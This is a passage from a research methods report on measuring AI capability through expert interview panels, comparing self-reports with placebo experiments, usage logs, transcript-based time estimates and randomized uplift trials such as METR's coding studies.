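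There is little reason to expect the factor to stay the same. In an earlier trial, people made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much AI had helped them. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server. A random group of 45 could use GitHub Copilot, an early AI tool that suggests code. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, so the Copilot group was 2.26 times as fast. On average, the Copilot group estimated that the tool had made them 35% more productive, which is 1.35/2.26 ≈ 0.60 of the measured uplift.

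The other programmers, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35%. Perhaps the people who used Copilot were repeating what they had expected and had learned little from the task. The estimate of the time saved was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. At the lower end, the programmers would have slightly overestimated the benefit.

The two trials differed in people, tools and tasks, so they don't show that anyone's error changed over time. But their errors differed enough that an analyst can't apply one study's correction to another. If a panel's error moved from 1.49 to 0.60 while the true uplift stayed at 1.5, the reported uplift would fall from about 2.2 to 0.9, and an unchanged tool would seem to have become a hindrance.

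Experience with AI may make the error larger. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. They predicted they would need 43.3 seconds with AI and needed 86.2. Those who had already done some of the tasks with AI believed more strongly afterwards that it was faster. If the same happens to experts, their error will grow from one wave of interviews to the next as they use AI more.

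*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 1,237 people. The participants accurately predicted how long simple tasks would take them alone. They expected to be faster with AI, but the actual times did not differ. They did not make this mistake when they imagined help from another person, so the error was not just general optimism about having a helper. They also found the tasks less effortful with AI, so an expert who says that AI saves her time may partly mean that it saves her effort.

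People who know about the error may make a smaller one, which could be why METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates in its 2026 survey. An engineer who reads news coverage of the trial between two interviews may therefore lower her estimate even if her tools have improved.

Overestimates seem to be more common than underestimates. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found more positive results where researchers asked for perceptions than where they measured something objective. But people who like a tool can apparently still give a sober answer to a specific question. Of the 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) who answered questions about Copilot, 86% were satisfied with it, yet about 60% reported saving less than an hour.

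None of these studies compares the same people's beliefs with a measured result at two dates. Until one does, we can't know whether the error cancels, and a panel should not assume that it does.

### Imaginary help

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, which can still make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers have run similar experiments in which people believe an AI is helping them when none is. Any difference between the conditions then comes from belief alone.

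Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people solve word puzzles online. For half of the puzzles, they told participants that an AI was reading their stress through the webcam and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty. In fact, the computer picked all the puzzles at random. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved 61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without it. Afterwards they lowered their estimates for both conditions, but they still thought they had done better with the AI.

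The effect depends on what participants are told about the AI. In a first experiment, with 255 people in separate groups, the webcam AI did not significantly raise expectations compared with no AI, but a simpler system that supposedly reacted to the participant's mistakes did.

People can keep high expectations of an AI even after being warned about it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked 64 people to recognise letters that flashed on a screen. The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and some had to prove that they had understood it. Even these participants expected to be faster and better overall with the AI, though they no longer expected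 to give more correct answers.

In the laboratory, belief also improved performance slightly. When participants thought the AI was on, they responded in 604 milliseconds and got 90.1% of the letters right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when they thought it was off. An expert who trusts a new model may likewise work a little harder with it, and some of her success would then come from her extra effort. An effect this small would hardly change a count of completed tasks.

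The most recent of these experiments is directly relevant to interviews. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and asked them to click on targets of different sizes and distances. The researchers described it as a normal mouse in one condition, and in the other two as a mouse with AI that predicted the user's movements or read signals from the body. The students rated their expected performance at 3.6 out of 7 when the mouse was described as normal and about 5.6 with either AI description. Their measured speed and accuracy and their workload ratings barely differed between conditions, and their usability ratings showed no reliable difference.

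When the researchers then interviewed the students, most said they had noticed the AI's support and described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster". One liked not having to make such large hand movements. A few wondered whether they had simply had more practice, but nobody suspected a trick, even when asked about deception. The students were describing a benefit that did not exist and that the standard rating scales had not shown. Interviews may be more vulnerable to hype than questionnaires, because people who have to explain their experience will look for an effect to talk about.

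However, these students were describing help from a mouse, which can't complete anyone's work. Interviewers regularly ask the panel which tasks AI completed, which leaves less room for imagination than asking whether it helped. Interviewers who also ask "And did AI help with anything else?" should expect less reliable answers and count them separately.

All these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the participants had little reason to find out whether the AI was real. Experts who use a tool for months have a better chance of noticing that it does nothing. But the developers in METR's trial had weeks to correct their belief and barely did so.

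Placebo research outside computing has found the same gap between perceived and actual performance. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which people expected a certain tone to improve or impair their thinking. Their expectation strongly affected how well they thought they had done, but not how well they did. The paper also cites studies in which expectation did change performance.

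### When people expect too little

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own predictions and those of several groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to be somewhat too optimistic.

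Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected less, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

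The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

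Some people expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very rapid progress, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd's scoring mixes formal forecasts with looser statements, and he chose which to include, but the misses in mathematics are too large for that to matter.

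This doesn't contradict METR's trial, because Todd scored predictions about future AI, while the developers in the trial misjudged how current AI was affecting their work. The same developer could easily have overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the spring of 2025 and underrated what its successors would do by the autumn of 2026. So the errors in panel members' forecasts don't show how to correct their reports about last month.

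Low expectations can still affect experts' reports about current AI, because they influence what experts try. A mathematician who believes that AI is decades away from solving her kind of problem won't spend an afternoon testing it on one. In September 2026 she reads about the Millennium problem and gives a model one of her own lemmas, which it proves. The panel's count rises in the October wave, although the model may have been able to prove the lemma since spring. To find out when models gained this ability, the researchers can give the same lemma to those available in earlier waves, provided that they are still accessible and her proof isn't online.

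Expectations also change, and that is when they distort a trend most. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have already raised their forecasts of AI's impact. If experts who expected too little in 2025 now expect a great deal, they may report more favorably on the same work by the same model than they would have a year ago.

### Designs that isolate hype

Interviews before and after a new model's release cannot easily separate the effect of hype from that of the model, because the model and the publicity usually arrive together. If a company announces a model some weeks before outsiders can use it, an extra round of interviews in those weeks would show how reports change when experts have heard about the model but cannot use it. If the panel's count rose from 16 to 18 in that round and to 22 after the release, the new model could not have caused the first five percentage points of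 the increase. The other ten might still include some hype, since a release brings more publicity.

Staggered access separates the effect of hype from the effect of using the model. For example, researchers draw lots to divide a panel of 40 experts into two equal groups. One group gets the new model immediately and the other waits until the next wave of interviews, while both read the same news.

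| Group | First wave | Second wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model at once | 8 of 20 (40%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | +25 points |
| Old model for one more wave | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | +5 points |

The waiting group's AI has not changed, so its rise of five points must come from something else, such as publicity or practice. If the first group would have risen by the same five points without the new model, the model's effect is the difference between the two differences:

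(65 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 20 points.

The panel as a whole went from 16 to 22, a rise of 15 percentage points. Five of those points are common to everyone, and the other ten come from the model, which added 20 points in the half of the panel that had it.

The 20-point estimate is imprecise. Suppose that in the first group six experts began to name the task and one stopped, while in the waiting group two began and one stopped. The standard error would be about 15 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 160 experts and the same percentages, it would be about seven points. A panel of 40 would have to combine many tasks to give a useful estimate. The third wave provides a second test, because the waiting group then receives the model. If the effect is real, about four more of that group's members should name the task.

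The design also relies on experts accepting a delay, but those who can buy a subscription may not wait. If five of the 20 in the waiting group get the new model on their own, the expected difference shrinks from 20 points to 15. The researchers should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because those five are probably the keenest users. Dividing the 15-point difference by the gap in access between the groups (0.75) then recovers the 20 points.

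Staggered access controls for news that reaches everyone, but not for participants knowing whether they have the newest model. The first group may look harder for improvements, and the waiting group may resent its old tool. A placebo-controlled study addresses this by comparing a working system with one that only appears to have the same function. Kosch and colleagues point out that such comparisons are standard in medicine but rare in research on user interfaces, where participants can often tell which system they have.

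With AI, researchers can show experts finished work and vary the name on it. The figures in this invented example are the shares of outputs that experts accept as complete.

| | Experts see the old model's name | Experts see the new model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Work by the old model | 40% | 46% |
| Work by the new model | 52% | 58% |

An ordinary comparison of 58% with 40% would show a rise of 18 points. The table shows that six of those points come from the new name and 12 from the work. If 40 experts judged five outputs of each kind, the standard error of the name's effect would be at least 3.5 points, so an effect of six points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers would also have to deceive the experts for a while, with approval from an ethics board and an explanation afterwards, and the deception could lose them some of the panel's goodwill.

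Hiding the models' names is a simpler way to keep hype out of the measurement, if that is the only aim. The people who rated texts for *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) did not know which language model had written them, and the models' average ratings hardly differed. The 24 students in *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) knew the names and chose which models to compare, because the researchers wanted to include the influence of familiar brands. That is reasonable in a study of trust, but in a study of capability, researchers could mistake the effect of marketing for an improvement in the models.

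Product names can sway AI judges too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), language models rated each other's texts under true and false names. In one comparison, the score for Claude's work fell from 60% to about 18% when the work was labeled as Gemini's. This is another reason to remove product names from the panel's transcripts before coding.

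Hiding a model's name works best when experts judge saved outputs. An expert who uses a model for a month will probably recognise it by its style or speed, even in a neutral interface. But blind judgements of saved outputs don't show how publicity affects what experts try and what they admit to, so they can't replace the comparison between groups.

The easiest way to check for hype is to ask experts in every wave what they achieved last month with a tool that has not changed, such as an old model that the researchers have stored and made available, or ordinary software that had no update. If reported results rise by five points for the old model and 15 for current AI, something other than progress, such as publicity, is probably raising both. If publicity raises both equally, subtracting the first increase from the second leaves ten points that publicity does not explain.

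Subtracting the change in experts' reports about an unchanged agent is a shaky way to correct for hype, because praise for a new agent can make an old one look worse. Reports about the old agent might then become less favorable even as hype inflates reports about the new one, and the subtraction would exaggerate progress. Experts may also stop using the old agent and have nothing to report. Researchers can avoid this by giving every expert the same short task to do with the old agent in each wave of interviews, and can then check the results themselves.

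## Comparison with usage logs

A usage log records what people asked an AI system to do and what the system did. Unlike an interview, it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or wish to please, and it contains details that experts forget. But it leaves out too much of the experts' work to show what AI is capable of, so there is still reason to interview 40 experts every six months.

### What a log records

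*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) describes a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone that kept a very simple log of each question, its answer, the time and a code for the teacher. The log of a coding agent also includes the files it edited and the commands it ran. For a panel, the most useful entries are those an interviewer needs to check a reported failure, such as the model and the instructions.

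Large AI companies have too many conversations for people to read, and their users expect privacy, so the companies use software to sort them. Anthropic samples Claude conversations every day and runs classifiers (programs that put texts into categories) on them. One classifier identifies the main thing Claude produced, such as a report, an email or an app, and finds one in 93% of chat conversations. Others label the purpose as work, private life or coursework, identify which occupation normally does such a task, and rate how much Claude decided for itself from 1 to 5. Anthropic publishes totals instead of conversations. When it compares occupations, it merges the ones with few people so that readers can't identify anyone.

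The labels describe the task rather than the person doing it. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions, probably because managers also use Claude for other work. In Sierra Leone, 40% of respondents said they had lent their phones to other teachers to use the chatbot, so one code could stand for several people.

### What a log leaves out

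Much of what determines whether AI completed a task to an expert's standard happens after the conversation, when the log has usually ended. The expert may then run the code, correct it, show it to a client or delete it. Anyone judging success from the log must therefore rely on indirect evidence. When METR had a language model assess coding transcripts, it told the model to count a request as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaint. An engineer who gives up and starts on something else would look the same in the transcript. METR found that the model tended to assume success when people left without objecting, and that it missed cases where someone undid the work in a later session.

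Most logs also cover only one company's product. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, surveyed 62 developers who code with AI. Of these, 42 used ChatGPT, 29 used GitHub Copilot and 23 used JetBrains AI Assistant, so at least 16 used more than one of the three. If a developer switches to another company's product, the first company's log shows a drop in her use, even though she may be using more AI overall.

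Usage logs also leave out the tasks that people don't give to an AI. Anthropic (2025) collected reasons for this when it interviewed its own engineers and researchers. One probably wouldn't use Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. Another was less likely to use it the more exciting the task was. Others kept design decisions for themselves because these required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. Only the last of these reasons has much to do with what Claude can do, and a log doesn't show which reason applied.

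METR warns that people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, so a high success rate in transcripts doesn't show how it would do on other tasks. The logged rate can fall as the AI improves. Suppose an expert has 100 tasks a month and gives an AI the 60 easiest, of which it completes 90%. It would complete 30% of the other 40, so its success rate over all her work would be 66%. A year later, she gives it all 100 tasks, and it completes 60% of the hard ones and still 90% of the easy ones. The logged rate has fallen from 90% to 78%, even though the AI's success rate over all her work has risen from 66% to 78%.

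People may also behave differently when they know they are being recorded. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) raises this problem for WildChat, a collection of conversations that researchers use.

### Collaboration and automation

In 2025, Anthropic compared what professionals told its AI interviewer with logs of Claude conversations. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as collaborative and 35% as automated, meaning that AI did tasks directly. In the logs, 47% of tasks were collaborative, 49% were automated, and the rest were unclassified.

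Anthropic suggests five possible explanations.

- The two groups may have been different. Anthropic recruited the interviewees through crowdwork platforms, while the logs came from Claude's users.
- Conversations may look more automated than the work really is, because people revise Claude's output afterwards. An editor who asks for a press release and spends an hour rewriting it leaves a log of one request and one answer.
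- People may use different companies' products for different tasks, such as Claude for finished code and another chatbot for discussing ideas.
- People may describe their habits inaccurately, perhaps because they remember them badly or because "I work with AI" sounds better than "AI does it for me".
- They may sincerely experience their use as more collaborative than the conversations suggest.

If people revise the output afterwards, the interviews are closer to the truth, but if they misremember, the logs are. If the groups differed, both figures could be correct. Anthropic couldn't tell which explanation was right because it had not matched the interviewees with their own conversations.

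The way Anthropic counted could also explain much of the gap. The interview figure is a share of people, and the log figure is a share of tasks. Suppose 65 of 100 people do 60% of their AI tasks collaboratively, the other 35 do 25% of theirs that way, and everyone does the same number of tasks. Then 65% of people can truthfully say that their use is mainly collaborative, yet the collaborative share of all tasks is

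0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.48,

which is almost what the logs showed.

The definitions may differ too. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automated if the user gives a simple order or if she keeps sending the result back with corrections, such as a request to make an email more casual. Many people would call the second case collaboration. Neither figure measures capability. Someone may work closely with an AI that could do the whole task alone, because she enjoys the work or is responsible for the result.

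### How much of a job AI could do

Anthropic's 2026 survey linked people's answers to their own usage logs. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, leaving about 9,700 people. Even 20 sessions give only a rough estimate of one person's usage. If half of someone's sessions are automated, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 sessions and 22 points with five. Averages over many people are much more precise.

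Respondents also estimated what share of their tasks at work AI could already handle without any help, choosing one of five answers from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic averaged the answers by occupation and compared them with the share of each occupation's tasks that it sees people doing with Claude. People in occupations with more logged use said that AI could do more of their work. The reported shares were consistently higher than the logged ones, but lower than an estimate of what a language model could do in theory, which Anthropic regards as an upper bound.

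Anthropic attributes the difference to workers not doing every task in their occupation, and to the survey disproportionately reaching people who use AI a lot. The two figures can be far apart even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an occupation consists of 20 tasks, and AI could do 12 of them (60%) to a professional standard. The log shows people using Claude for six tasks (30%), including one that it always gets wrong. A worker whose own job includes only ten of the 20 tasks, eight of which AI can do, truthfully answers 80%. The log figure is too low because it omits tasks that nobody has tried, even though it includes one that fails, and the worker's figure is too high for the occupation because it covers only her own job.

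An expert's answer also depends on her standards. People with at least 15 years of experience reported a share about 10 points lower than people in their first year of work. People in high-income countries also reported a share about 10 points lower than people elsewhere. Both groups may do harder tasks or notice more faults. Experienced workers were especially likely to name building trust and managing people as things AI would never be able to do. A panel that replaced its senior engineers with junior ones could therefore report a higher share even if the AI had not changed.

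People who used Claude in a more automated way also thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by handing over whole tasks, or they may have already believed it and delegated for that reason. A single survey can't show which came first. With several waves of interviews, researchers could see whether experts raise their estimates before or after they begin to delegate more.

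### Remembered use and logged use

Researchers were checking people's reports of phone and internet use against logs long before chatbots were common. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 such comparisons from 44 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use. The reports therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variance in logged use (0.38 squared).

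Group averages were also unreliable. The average report was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in the other 23, so no standard correction would work. The logs also contain errors, since some count an app running in the background as active use, but Parry and colleagues still expect them to be more accurate than self-reports.

Most of these studies were about phones, which people use in many short bursts that are hard to remember separately. The panel's question about completed tasks should be easier to answer. But several studies found that how accurately people reported their use depended partly on how much they used the medium, so experts' errors may also change as they use AI more.

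In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, staff said that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it gave them a productivity gain of 50%. The study's main trend relied on their memory, because they also supplied the figures for a year earlier, which were 28% and 20%.

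The figures for the earlier year are recollections. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, asked about 12 months ago and about today in one sitting, so a belief that AI keeps improving could have exaggerated the rise. It also began by asking for the respondent's name. The answer options were coarse. Usage was reported in 20-point bands, so a rise from 39% to 41% moved an engineer up a band, but a rise from 21% to 39% did not. The productivity question had one option for getting less done and six for getting more done.

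Anthropic says that the gains its staff reported are roughly in line with a 67% rise in merged code changes per engineer per day when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. But if staff went from 1.2 to 1.5 times what they could do without AI, their output should have risen by only 25% (1.5/1.2 − 1). Staff may have underestimated their progress or begun to split their work into smaller changes. The two figures may also cover different people and periods.

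The transcripts show a trend that doesn't depend on memory. Between February and August 2025, Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 per transcript to 21.2, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Claude may have become better at working alone, but engineers may also have become more willing to let it, as the interviews suggest. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now use for their daily commute. People may still check Claude's work even when they send fewer messages, since more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

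Because Anthropic sampled transcripts from each period, it could measure only shares of use, not total amounts. New features rose from 14.3% of Claude Code use in February to 36.9% in August. Out of every 1,000 sessions in February, 143 were for new features. If that number had stayed the same while other sessions fell from 857 to 245, the share would have risen just as much. Such a fall is unlikely because staff reported using Claude more, but the shares alone don't rule it out.

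A change of product can also shift a trend in usage logs. In 2026, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale in Claude Code than in its chat products. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of messages in chat and one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions used the most capable models more often, but the difference was still 0.26 points among sessions that ran on Sonnet models. If experts move from chat to Claude Code between two waves of interviews, their logs will show more autonomy even if the models stay the same.

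### Logs of the work itself

Some researchers record what programmers do in their editors or what code they save, instead of what they ask an AI. Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed 152 million actions in JetBrains code editors on 800 devices, from October 2022 to October 2024. Programmers had used JetBrains AI Assistant every month since April 2024 on half of the devices, and never on the other half.

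| Average change per month in the monthly count | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Of the 62 developers in the survey, 82% thought AI had made them more productive, but about half had noticed no change in how often they edited code or switched between tasks. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes developers' work in ways they often don't notice.

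This may be true, but the survey respondents were not the people in the logs, so the study can't show that any particular developer was mistaken. Some of the changes are also easy to overlook. A rise of 6.4 window switches each month comes to about 150 more per month after two years, or seven more per working day. 39 of the 62 respondents did not name JetBrains AI Assistant among their tools, although all of them used AI, so people like them could have been counted as "non-users" in the logs. The measures are also dated, since a developer whose agent writes a whole module may type very little.

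Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, linked people's answers to records of their work. They studied 39 employees of NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public-sector organisation, and collected two years of their commits (saved changes to code). The 25 who used Copilot committed more than twice as often as the 14 who didn't, but they had already done so in the year before Copilot arrived, and their activity did not change significantly after they adopted it. A comparison of the two groups made only after adoption could have wrongly attributed the difference to Copilot.

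Every Copilot user reported either no change in productivity or an increase, including many whose activity had fallen. The correlation between the change in commits and the reported change in productivity was 0.17, which was not statistically significant. With 25 people, though, the study is too small to show that the two are unrelated. The confidence interval runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.53, which includes the correlation of 0.38 that Parry and colleagues found for digital media.

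The 13 interviews suggest why people might feel more productive without committing more. One senior developer said that Copilot saved him time on template code and looking up syntax, and made his day "flow" better. Stray and colleagues also consider that people may have felt more productive because they had expected to. Commits don't record effort or time spent searching, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

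Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, found a similar pattern in three teams at a consulting firm. Over about 13 months, they combined data from the teams' software tools with surveys twice in every work cycle. Performance and perceived efficiency rose while the amount of coding activity stayed flat, which they interpret as the teams doing more valuable work rather than more work. Ten projects met the basic requirements, but the researchers lost five because they couldn't extract the data or clients' confidentiality rules restricted access. A study that needs logs can therefore have its own selection problem, since it is least likely to include the most confidential work.

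### Time savings estimated from transcripts

METR has tried to measure how much time AI saves without asking anyone to work without it. Seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 Claude Code transcripts in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each one and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the work. METR divided this by the time that the person had spent:

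time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI.

The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x for different people. The person with the highest result also ran the most agents in parallel, more than two at a time on average.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much AI helped, because they cover only work done with Claude Code. Someone who works four hours with a 4x speedup and spends four hours in meetings does 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5x. The model also tended to overestimate how long work would have taken without AI when METR compared its estimates with 34 human ones, though it was typically within a factor of two or three.

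METR's method of counting time with AI may also raise the result. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed at least one message. Suppose an engineer sends an instruction at 10:05 and studies the result until she replies at 10:45. She has spent 40 minutes, but only two windows count, which is 20 minutes. If the task would have taken her two hours by hand, the factor comes out as 6x when it should be 3x.

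Several of the staff also estimated their own time savings at the end of a day, and all their estimates were lower than the figures from the transcripts. Nobody measured how long the work would have taken without AI, though, unlike in METR's trial of early-2025 tools. People can supply facts missing from a transcript. One staff member looked at eight pieces of finished work and said that nearly half of it, by estimated time, would not have happened without AI.

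METR considers a single impressive success in a transcript to be evidence of capability, just as a well-documented success in an interview is. The advantage of a transcript is that someone else can inspect every step.

### Asking experts about their own sessions

Interviewers often ask for a recent example, as in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation. The expert is likely to choose a memorable one. An interviewer with access to a log can instead pick some of the expert's sessions from the past month at random and ask what happened to the result of each.

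The engineer on the imaginary panel had an agent write tests for a billing module and threw out its attempt at a database migration. In this example, these were two of five relevant tasks that month.

| Task | What happened | Log alone | Her memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing tests | She fixed two lines and used them | Completed | Completed |
| Database migration | She closed the session without comment, then did it by hand | Completed | Failed |
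| Date bug | She used the AI's fix | Completed | Forgotten |
| Design document | She used a draft from another company's chatbot | No record | Completed |
| Security review | She never gave it to an AI | No record | Not mentioned |

AI completed three of the tasks. The count from the log is also three, but only because it wrongly includes the migration and leaves out the design document. The expert names two from memory. When the interviewer shows her the sessions, she remembers the date bug and explains that she discarded the migration. The last two tasks have no sessions in the log, so the interviewer has to ask which other AI tools she used and what she chose not to give to an AI.

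The same procedure can correct a success rate for a whole month. Suppose she had 60 work sessions, and a classifier labels 48 as completed and 12 as failed. The interviewer draws eight of the 48 and four of the 12. She says that she later discarded the results of two of the eight "completed" sessions, and that one of the four "failed" ones ended in work she used. The corrected estimate is

48 × 6/8 + 12 × 1/4 = 39 sessions,

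or 65% of the 60, when the log alone gave 80%. With only 12 sessions, the standard error is about 13 points. If all 40 experts did the same and their sessions varied about as much, the average for the panel would have a standard error of about two points. This is still a success rate for tasks that experts chose to give to an AI, so it can't replace the question about the others.

The engineer should open the sessions on her own screen, and the interviewer should write down only the task, the model and the outcome. She can skip private conversations, which make up about 35% of Claude chats even on weekdays. The first wave covers sessions that took place before she knew anyone would ask about them. From the second wave on, she will expect to be asked, so researchers should not tell her in advance which weeks they will sample.

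The researchers also need a unit that means the same thing in every wave. A session used to be a short exchange with a chatbot, but an agent can now work for hours in one session and finish several tasks. If experts move from short sessions to long ones, the number of completed sessions may fall while the number of completed tasks rises. The interviewer can avoid this problem by sampling random working days instead of sessions and asking about every task the expert gave to an AI on those days.

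## Comparison with uplift studies and measured output

A log can record what an engineer did with AI on a given day, but not how long the same work would have taken her without it. An interviewer can ask her, but she can only estimate the answer. An uplift study measures it by having people work both with and without AI, with the condition assigned at random.

Researchers can randomly assign AI access to participants or, as METR did in its early-2025 trial, to individual tasks. Randomizing by task makes the tasks with and without AI equally hard on average, so dividing the average time without AI by the average time with it gives the uplift. This figure doesn't depend on what anyone believes about AI, which is a large advantage over interviews.

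### Uplift without capability, and capability without uplift

Even a perfect uplift study would not measure capability. An AI that can do a whole task may save an expert no time if she has to check its work at length. An AI can also save her time on a task it can't complete. Suppose no AI can complete a ten-hour analysis, but one can clean the data, which cuts that part from four hours to half an hour. The analysis now takes 6.5 hours, so her uplift is 10/6.5, or about 1.5. If an interviewer asked which tasks AI had completed, she would leave out the analysis, though she might name the data cleaning.

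Uplift can also change while the AI stays the same. If an engineer needs four hours for a job with AI and eight without, her uplift is 2. After two years of relying on AI, she may be out of practice and need ten hours without it. Her uplift is then 2.5, although neither the AI nor her work with it has improved.

### METR's trial of late-2025 tools

The group without AI is becoming the hardest part of an uplift study to organise. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how this difficulty spoiled METR's second trial of coding tools, which began in August 2025. The trial included 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on their own open-source projects and provided data on more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, as in the first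 trial.

Among the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, mainly because of what participants said in surveys and conversations.

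Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial was "torn" between helping to update the evidence and using AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the tools' benefit, but it suggests why a modest fee may not persuade people to work without them.

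Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. With AI, all ten take 6 × 9.5 + 4 × 4 = 73 hours instead of 100, a saving of 27%. If she withholds those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be 5%, however carefully she records her hours.

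Some participants also said they were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI was too short. Developers who used agents often did something unrelated while the agent worked, which made it hard to say how long the task had taken. If an agent runs for 50 minutes and the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions and checking, the time could be recorded as 10 minutes or an hour. Some said the quality of the finished work also differed, for example in how many tests they wrote.

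The recorded times did not cover tasks that developers never submitted, so METR could learn about the withheld tasks only by asking. The answers revealed the likely direction of the error but not its size. METR also relied on conversations for its main conclusion, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and called the measured data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. This is awkward because the measurements were meant to replace people's impressions, and developers had badly misjudged their own speed in the first trial. Their reports of withholding tasks may be more reliable, since these describe what they did rather than how fast they worked.

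METR considered several new designs. One was to pay developers more and run shorter, more intensive trials. Another was to have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop developers from withholding individual tasks but would lead more of them to refuse to join.

### Two models and one task

Another option is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning (giving a trained model further training) run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

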